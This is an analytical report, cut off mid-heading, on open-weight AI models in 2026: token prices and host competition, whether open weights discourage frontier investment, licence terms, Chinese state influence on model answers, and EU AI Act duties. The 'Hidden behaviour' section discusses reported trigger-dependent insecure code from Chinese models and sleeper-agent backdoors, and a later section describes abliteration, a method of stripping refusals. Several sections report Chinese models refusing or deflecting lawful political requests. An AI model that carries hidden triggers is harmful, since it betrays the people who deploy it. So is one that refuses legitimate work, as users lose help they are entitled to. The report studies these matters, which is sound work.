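The new competitors are few and mostly Chinese. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

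### What has happened to prices

The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026. On Vercel, it fell by 23.2% in August alone, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

The average price fell partly because customers changed what they bought. AI agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% the previous December. Agents reread their earlier work many times, and hosts charge about an eighth as much for text they have kept in a cache, or temporary store. The average price would therefore have fallen even if no company had cut its prices. Customers also moved to cheaper models.

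Listed prices give better evidence of competition between hosts. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the prices of 421 paid models daily for 90 days, ending on 19 November. It counted 732 changes, 97% of them to open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of closed ones. This is consistent with several hosts competing to sell the same open model while each closed model has a single price list. However, about four in ten changes restored an earlier price, so many were not lasting cuts.

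The same record shows little sign that open models force closed developers to cut prices. Use of open-weight models rose quickly during those months, yet the listed prices of almost all closed models stayed the same. Closed developers may have responded by launching cheaper models or giving large customers private discounts. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, found that closed models typically cost 5.6 times as much as open ones and that the gap had not measurably changed since 2023.

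Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Nobody has worked out how much of this drop came from open weights and how much from better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers.

Price per token can also mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. In *Kimi*, a comparison by the investor Wing VC, K3 cost $0.94 per benchmark task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra cost $0.55 and Grok 4.5 cost $0.31.

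### Who gains while chips are scarce

Customers can download weights for free but still have to pay to run them, so much of the money they save on a model may go to whoever owns the chips. Wing VC expected K3 to benefit companies that sell computing power, memory and hosting. It noted that the valuation of Fireworks, a hosting company, had risen from $4 billion to $17.5 billion in seven months.

A Letter a Day, a business newsletter, calls one version of this strategy "layer defense", in which a company that dominates one part of the industry pays to make another part cheap. The newsletter's example is Nvidia, which it says is investing $26 billion in open-weight research and development. If customers pay less to the developers of closed models, they can spend more on Nvidia's chips.

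Hosting has become more competitive by one measure, the number of companies serving models through OpenRouter, which rose from 78 to 131 in a year. But that count is a poor guide to concentration, because a few large hosts could handle most of the traffic and small ones may rent their machines from the same cloud companies. The OECD's 2025 data also suggest that hosting is concentrated geographically, with providers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore having the largest offerings of open-weight models.

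Customers still gain if hosts have to compete. Alderson says in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies host open models, generally for less than a tenth of what frontier models cost per token. This competition limits what any one host can charge, but it does much less about a shortage of chips, which raises costs for all hosts.

### Whether open weights discourage investment

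Cheap models could have a drawback that current prices don't reflect. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball of OpenAI argued in a post reproduced by onusoz (2026) that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. In a later exchange reported by cloudmagazin (2026), he limited the claim to the development of better models. He thought open models spread existing AI about as quickly as closed ones do.

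His reasoning depends on how developers recover their costs. In a separate comment, which Willison reproduces in *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, Ball said that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up and profits fall. Ball was talking about delays to releases, but an open rival would shorten the same period.

Suppose a model costs K to train and sells for T months. It earns π a month until a comparable open model appears after L months, and a smaller amount π′ after that. Training pays if

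πL + π′(T − L) > K.

A hypothetical model costs $3 billion and sells for a year, earning $500 million a month until a comparable open model arrives and $100 million a month afterward. The developer earns $4 billion and makes a profit if the open model takes seven months to arrive, but earns $2.8 billion and loses money if it takes four. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills. An investor who expects the shorter lag might not fund the model.

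Ball thinks this could end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI because private companies can't profit from it. He says that while he was in government, people who wanted faster AI development lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at subsidised rates and give them away.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation, replied six days later in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Stout argues that parts of the AI market are becoming a commodity, a product that customers can get from many interchangeable suppliers, and that "a commodity is not communism." Private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software, which anyone can use without leaving less for others. The businesses built on Linux show that investment can move elsewhere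 rather than disappear.

Stout also says Ball's argument is inconsistent, because customers who still want the best models will pay for them despite free substitutes, and those who switch have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra money.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. Customers might value a new model highly and still refuse to pay much for it if they expect a free model with the same abilities within a few months. Nobody would finance the new model, even though it would be worth more to its users than it cost to build. Countries grant patents partly to deal with this problem. Linux is an imperfect counterexample because programmers could build it in small steps, whereas a frontier model requires a huge investment before anyone can use it.

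Economic theory gives Ball some support, but there is little evidence on how large the effect is. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* cites an economic model by Xu and others in which rivals benefit from what an open developer reveals, so investment falls and society is worse off. It also says empirical researchers have largely neglected the trade-off.

There is no sign in OpenRouter's figures that closed developers are running short of customers. Spending there grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models still received nearly three-quarters of it. Even if they had received all the spending in January, their sales through OpenRouter would have grown about sixfold. Those sales might have grown faster without open competitors, and weekly spending has lagged behind token use since early October, so Ball could still be right about the next few years.

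Ball has an obvious interest in the question. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out that open models probably undermine the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, agrees with Ball about the mechanism. Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* says thinner profits will leave closed developers with less to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money.

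Lambert nonetheless thinks the result is good for society, because slower progress leaves more time to solve safety problems and reduces the power of a few companies. If he is right, Ball's only mistake is to treat a real effect as a loss. People who expect great medical or scientific benefits from the next models would still consider the delay a loss.

### Licences that make large sellers negotiate

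Some developers now publish weights but try to keep part of the revenue. By May 2026, Kimi and Mistral had added restrictive conditions to their licences, Alibaba was keeping more models behind its API, and Meta had stopped publishing its newest weights, according to a summary of Alderson's article. Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which limit what the original manufacturer can charge, and fears that a small group of companies will keep prices high if developers stop releasing open models. However, Alibaba announced two months later that it would publish a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights.

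K3's licence could weaken competition between hosts, which is where the evidence for lower prices is strongest. Companies that sell access to the model need Moonshot's agreement once their yearly revenue passes $20 million, and a host could reach that limit while still small by the standards of cloud computing. If chips rent for $3 an hour, running the recommended 64 continuously costs about $1.7 million a year, so $20 million would pay for about twelve installations.

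Moonshot could then charge each large host a fee, which customers would end up paying, or refuse to let the host sell K3. The licence may be one reason most hosts matched Moonshot's price on the first day, but they could also have copied it until they knew their own costs.

These fees would also help answer Ball, since a developer that earns money from hosts can pay for its next model. They complicate another of Stout's arguments, that Chinese companies can hardly be "dumping" their models (selling below cost to ruin competitors) because a company that gives its weights away has no obvious way to raise prices later. Moonshot's licence gives it a way to charge large hosts more. DeepSeek raised its own prices for output by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 on 16 August, according to Mozilla.

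Customers have some protection against both. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek on any model whose weights it has published, and stricter terms for a new model don't change the licence on an old one. A large host that rejects Moonshot's terms for K3 can keep selling K2, which has looser terms, as long as customers are willing to use a model from 2025.

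## Do models carry the political values of the state they come from?

Customers can switch between hosts of Kimi K3, but every host starts from the same weights. Cheap access to Chinese models could therefore spread the Chinese government's limits on political speech. The chairmen who led the House Homeland Security Committee's inquiry warn that a company that adopts a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it".

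### How political content enters a model

A model first picks up political content from its training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that match articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found about 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

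The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on more such text to see whether it would change the model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 articles changed its description of China from an autocracy to a democracy. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese text, so the same articles might change a large commercial model less.

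In a later stage of training, people or other models grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common method maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the grade for answer y to question x. The second term penalises the model π for moving too far from its starting version π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in the formula is political. If the graders reward evasive answers about Tiananmen, the model learns evasion in the same way that it learns good manners.

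Developers also choose which tests to aim for. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Tencent and others advertise high scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese benchmarks that include questions on the accepted account of China's political system.

Online services can also filter political questions and answers. A downloaded copy lacks these filters but can still answer less freely than the online service, as Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence* when they compared two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The published model, running on Hugging Face without internet access, kept close to the Chinese government's positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. Moonshot's international chatbot, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing Human Rights Watch among others. On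 other questions it began to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

The refusals seem to come from a filter, and web search probably explains the balanced answers, though Moonshot had also given the chatbot extra training. Much of the official line was in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

### China's rule on "core socialist values"

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve. The list includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom, so it gives developers little guidance by itself.

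The prohibitions that follow are more specific. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) translates the first as a ban on "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". Others cover separatism, threats to social stability and harm to the nation's image, and a company could violate the last of these even if its model's answer is accurate.

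Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. According to Colville and colleagues, a company must submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. A standards committee under the agency has published sample test questions. One, listed under separatism, is how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan.

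The rule exempts organisations that develop a model without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so Pan and Xu overstate its scope when they describe it as requiring approval of all Chinese models. If someone in Lyon downloads K3, that does not by itself bring either Moonshot or the downloader under the rule.

In practice, the rule can still affect the copy in Lyon. A company that sells at home and abroad has to make its model acceptable at home, and has little reason to pay for a less restricted version for foreigners. Colville and colleagues report that most of the models China promotes abroad through official partnerships are models that companies have registered at home, or fine-tuned versions of them.

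### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the US government's first official evaluation of a Chinese developer's models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the testers used "politically sensitive questions". The ratio alone doesn't show how common the problem is, since 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% are both four to one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the evaluation had a promotional purpose as well as a scientific one.

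Two months later, NIST tested Kimi K2 Thinking and reported actual levels, measuring what share of the Communist Party's talking points the model agreed with on each question. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives an average of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with lower averages in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because NIST had enlarged its set of questions. NIST's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 reported on five domains, from cyber skills to mathematics, but not on political content.

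Pan and Xu put each of 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and Baichuan 60%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

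The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were avoiding politics, not just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rule took effect, refused only 10% of questions. Pan and Xu warn that this does not prove the rule caused the later refusals. Seven of their nine models date from 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then made versions that changed only the place names and the word for the government. They gave all the versions to four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, and four American ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the share of English requests each group refused.

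| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi drew up a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to help mobilise people more often (59.7%) than requests to help express a view (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the activity supported the government. This resembles the behaviour of China's internet censors, who, according to earlier research, tolerate some criticism but suppress posts that could mobilise people.

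This is strong evidence that the models treat China differently, because a generally cautious model would refuse a petition in Canada too. But Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the filters around them, so a downloaded copy might refuse less often. Broader comparisons are also less reliable. In their comparison of how the two groups handled harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on political requests was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

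The American models' 22.9% also needs an explanation. Their developers may have made them cautious about activities that could put a user in China at risk, but Liu and colleagues did not investigate the reasons.

### The language of the question

NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking far more censored in Chinese than in English, but other researchers have found different patterns. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank by 42 percentage points when they asked in Chinese. Part of the reason is that the models deflected 23% of the time in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would miss these deflections.

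*Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin across about 30 topics. Colville and colleagues, however, found that a Qwen3 model aggressively defended China's policy in Xinjiang in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi.

The effect extends beyond questions about China. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers. The audit had only seven questions, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. A ministry choosing a model would need to test it in every language its staff and citizens use.

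### American and European models

Models from democracies have political leanings too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without revealing their interest in opinions. In a new conversation, each model rated how positive its own description was. The researchers grouped the figures by the causes they were known for and compared the average ratings.

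Compared with the other American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality, inclusion and the environment. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end of the main scale in French and Spanish. The models date from late 2024, so the ranking may have changed.

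Chinese models also differed from one another. Baidu's was relatively favourable to centralised planning, while Alibaba's was more sympathetic to disadvantaged groups and environmental causes. Buyl and colleagues suspect that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, a company's customers, as well as its government, influence its model's politics.

A state can also influence models made in countries where it has no authority. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without telling them which was which. On questions about China's leaders and institutions, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, and on other subjects about half the time. The researchers then used an automated judge to compare answers about 37 countries.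 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended to describe a government more favourably in the national language if the country's press was less free. This is a correlation, but it fits what happened when the researchers trained Llama 2 on state media.

Some of this influence leads to false answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots, ten of them Western, on ten false claims that favour Beijing. The chatbots repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. An earlier audit, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time across both languages. The two audits are only roughly comparable, because a chatbot can fail to correct a claim without repeating it.

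Buyl and colleagues do not call any of these models biased, because they doubt there is a neutral position from which to measure bias. They are probably right when the question is how warmly a model should describe a trade unionist or a nationalist. But the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is false whatever one's politics. Tests of accuracy, and tests like Liu and colleagues' that change only the country in a request, are therefore a better basis for criticising a model than how favourably it describes political figures on average.

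### What retraining removes

People who download a model can try to change its political content. In February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published a retrained version called R1 1776. Perplexity said it had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, gathered some 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. By the company's own assessment, the new version answered questions the original had avoided and reasoned just as well.

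Other developers used a cheaper method called abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's internal activations that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. Colville and colleagues say that versions of DeepSeek modified this way still gave answers in line with official guidance. That makes sense, because a model that can no longer refuse will answer from what it learned in training. If its training data presents Beijing's account of Xinjiang as fact, removing refusal may only make the model repeat that account more readily.

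Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can also leave its political content in place. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 with a government grant. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one answer it said it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". NurAI, a Malaysian model based on DeepSeek V3 and intended for Muslim users, seemed to fall back on DeepSeek's training when the researchers wrote in Chinese or made typing errors in sensitive questions.

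Distillation can also pass the restrictions to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence, paid for the study. It was qualitative and put each question to a model only a few times, so it shows that some content survives but not how much. Measuring how much would require giving a model the same large set of questions before and after retraining, in several languages, and scoring refusals separately from slanted or false answers.

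The law firm in Lyon would probably never notice any of this in its contracts. A newspaper or a school using K3 would have more reason to pay for retraining. It would need people who know the subject well enough to recognise a slanted answer.

### Hidden behaviour

A reader who knows the facts can see when an answer is slanted. Some American officials worry more about faults that appear only in certain circumstances, and the House committees' fifth finding is that ordinary evaluations may miss them.

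In June 2026 a report that Chinese models write less secure code for American users added to this worry. The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records significantly more vulnerabilities in that code and says specific prompts triggered them. Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* compares the models to spies waiting for a signal.

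Comparing the model to a sleeper agent suggests that its developer intended the bad code, and intent is much harder to establish than the bad code itself. "Sleeper Agents", by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that a developer can plant a trigger in a model, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done so. The bad code could also be a side effect of training the model to be evasive about politics, or the model may be reacting to small changes in wording, as models often do.

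The flaws are dangerous to a bank that runs the code whatever their cause, but researchers could narrow down the explanations by repeating each coding task many times and changing only the user's nationality. If the code were equally bad for French or Brazilian users, or if American models showed the same pattern, a plot against Americans would be unlikely. A planted trigger might also produce the same exploitable flaw repeatedly, whereas a side effect would probably produce a variety of ordinary mistakes.

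The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is about distillation, not hidden behaviour. If the agencies are right that Chinese developers distilled American models, this might have made the Chinese models' politics more American, since models distilled from R1 picked up R1's habits. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### The American order on neutral AI

Democracies have begun to set standards for political content too. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not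 deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A supplier can comply by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

The order is much narrower than China's rule. It covers what federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A developer can turn down federal contracts and sell any model it likes to other customers, whereas a Chinese company cannot offer the public a chatbot that violates Article 4.

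Critics can still object that the order threatens free expression. Buyl and colleagues argue that attempts to enforce neutrality could restrict freedom of speech and information, and are open to political abuse because nobody can define neutrality. The order's wording supports their concern, because the only dogma it names is one that the president's opponents tend to support. A developer could reasonably conclude that officials would look harder for bias in that direction.

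The order could also affect users outside the government. Training and maintaining separate models is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts might change the version it sells to everyone. China's domestic rule reaches foreign users in much the same way. The American pressure is weaker because a developer can refuse the contract, but it grows with the value of the contracts.

Supporters reply that a government needs some basis for choosing its tools. A tax office can require its chatbot to explain the tax code without campaigning for or against it, just as it can give instructions to an employee. The company can still publish any other model, and the public can use it.

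American courts make a similar distinction for grants. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make health charities adopt its position on prostitution in return for funding. The government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, a condition on the copy of a model that an agency uses is easier to defend than one that forces changes to the public version.

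The supporters' reply is convincing when the standard is about accuracy or disclosure, which outsiders can check. It is weaker when officials decide case by case what counts as dogma. The order is more publicly accountable than China's system in important ways, because companies can challenge it in court and voters can elect a president who will revoke it. But Congress did not pass it, and the next president could replace DEI with a different example of dogma.

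Buyl and colleagues want governments to require transparency about the choices that shape a model's politics and to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Open weights could help meet the agencies' needs and address the critics' fears. An agency could fine-tune its own copy to suit its work and publish the tests it used, without changing the version everyone else downloads.

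## What EU and US law asks of open models, and how far it reaches

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. A company in Beijing that posts free weights for Europeans to download therefore has duties under the Act. The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies on state laws, export controls and the government's own purchasing. President Trump's order on neutral AI, for example, applies only to federal agencies and their suppliers.

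### The duties that open models escape

In *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains how it interprets this part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion weights, so the class includes many small models as well as Kimi K3.

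Developers of qualifying open models escape three duties.

| Duty | Open model with a qualifying licence | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
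| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders | No | No | Yes |

EU legislators justified the exemption by saying that free models help research and the economy, and that a developer is already being transparent if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The Commission adds that weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so developers still have duties on both.

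That reasoning is sound for training data, but it also casts doubt on part of the exemption. The technical documentation describes how the developer tested the model and the results, which outsiders can't learn from the weights either. Chae and colleagues found that the model cards of popular open models often contain only general safety warnings, so for many small models nobody outside the company will see the test results.

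### Which licences qualify

A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone obtain the model for free, use it, modify it and pass it on. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails, because large companies that sell access to language models must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. The European Commission disqualifies models whose terms require a separate commercial licence or set conditions based on a product's number of users. Moonshot would therefore have the first five duties in the table even if K3 posed no systemic risk. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence and most Qwen models have Apache 2.0, both of which grant all four rights.

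A developer can impose some conditions without losing the exemption. It may require users to credit it or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may check who is downloading the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. A ban on weapons development could therefore be acceptable under the AI Act, although the traditional open-source definition doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use.

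The developer must not charge for the model indirectly, for instance by making users buy support before they can run it. The Commission also treats requiring personal data for access as payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as a premium version with more tools.

These rules give developers a reason to choose a freer licence, but probably a weak one. The exemption saves a company some paperwork and the cost of a European representative. A company that hopes to earn millions from large hosts, as Moonshot does, would probably accept the paperwork.

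### When the exemption ends

An open model loses the exemption if it is a systemic-risk model, meaning one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The rule of thumb for training compute, six times the weights used per token times the number of training tokens, shows how close a large open model can come. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs

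6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it. The threshold lies at about 33 trillion tokens. China's draft export rules set their computing limit ten times higher.

The European Commission gives this formula only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, so the formula multiplies by the total number of weights. Using it for a mixture-of-experts model with K3's 2.8 trillion weights and 30 trillion tokens would give 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold. But the Commission's more general method counts the operations the model actually performs, so it makes sense to count only the active weights.

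A model whose original training used 9 × 10²⁴ operations can still exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, because developers must also count later training, such as fine-tuning, and the computing they use to generate private synthetic data, including data they throw away. An extra 11% or slightly more would put the model over. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

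A developer that distils another model doesn't have to count the computing used to train the original. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, the computing Anthropic used to train Claude would not count towards K3's total. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still stay under the threshold, and the rules for models above it would then apply only if the Commission designated the model.

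A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training begins. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, but not that safeguards have made it safe. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would count as reducing the risk, but the model would stay in the class.

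Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so many of their developers may be able to make this argument. The Commission says the standard rises as the frontier advances. A model nearly as capable as last spring's best closed model could be dangerous and yet no longer count as one of the most advanced. UK testers found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on some simulated networks. Deciding whether that is enough to count as one of the most advanced would take judgement, as would any decision to designate a model for its impact.

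The procedure is good at holding the Commission accountable. Before the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The final decision must include reasons, and the developer can challenge it in court. Anthropic had no comparable protections when the June order took Fable 5 offline.

Some of the extra duties fit open models poorly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them, and a developer can't watch for incidents on other people's computers. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges the second problem. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

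### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the Act, the "provider" of a model is the company that uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, not the site. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

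The law firm in Lyon would be far below this limit. Suppose it fine-tunes a model that uses 50 billion weights per token on 10,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each. By the same formula, the fine-tuning takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the limit. To reach the limit, the firm would have to train on 11 trillion tokens.

A company that exceeded it would have to document only its own changes and training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the company would also take on the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission.

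The one-third test spares almost everyone who adapts a model for ordinary work, as the Commission intended, but it also spares most people who remove safeguards. Abliteration, one way of removing them, needs little computing but can change a model's risk more than a year of training on contracts would. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk. It would then have to find the person responsible, who may have uploaded the altered copy under a false name.

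The original developer is therefore mainly responsible for small modifications. The Commission says that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of refusals. This gives the developer of an open systemic-risk model a good reason to test a copy without safeguards, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

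The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Most of the changes concern AI systems, the finished products built on models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for many high-risk systems will now apply from 2027 and 2028. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained sole responsibility for systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The political agreement behind the amendments did not change the core duties of model developers, according to the reference site Your AI Reference.

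Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models, and another covered copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had not published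 summaries of their training content. Releasing a model under a free licence does not exempt a company from its copyright duties or from publishing this summary.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers are a serious threat for a closed model, but for an open one they would work much better before publication than after. The Commission encourages developers to contact it informally while they are still training their models.

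The Commission may not have enough people to do this well. Its model evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to check claims about training compute and test results, and to be ready to escalate from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

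The concern about training compute is particularly relevant to open models. Anyone can count a published model's weights, but only the developer knows how many tokens the model was trained on and how much computing was used afterwards. A developer that trained on 40 trillion tokens but reported 30 trillion would avoid the presumption, and no one could tell from the published files.

### From federal monitoring to state laws

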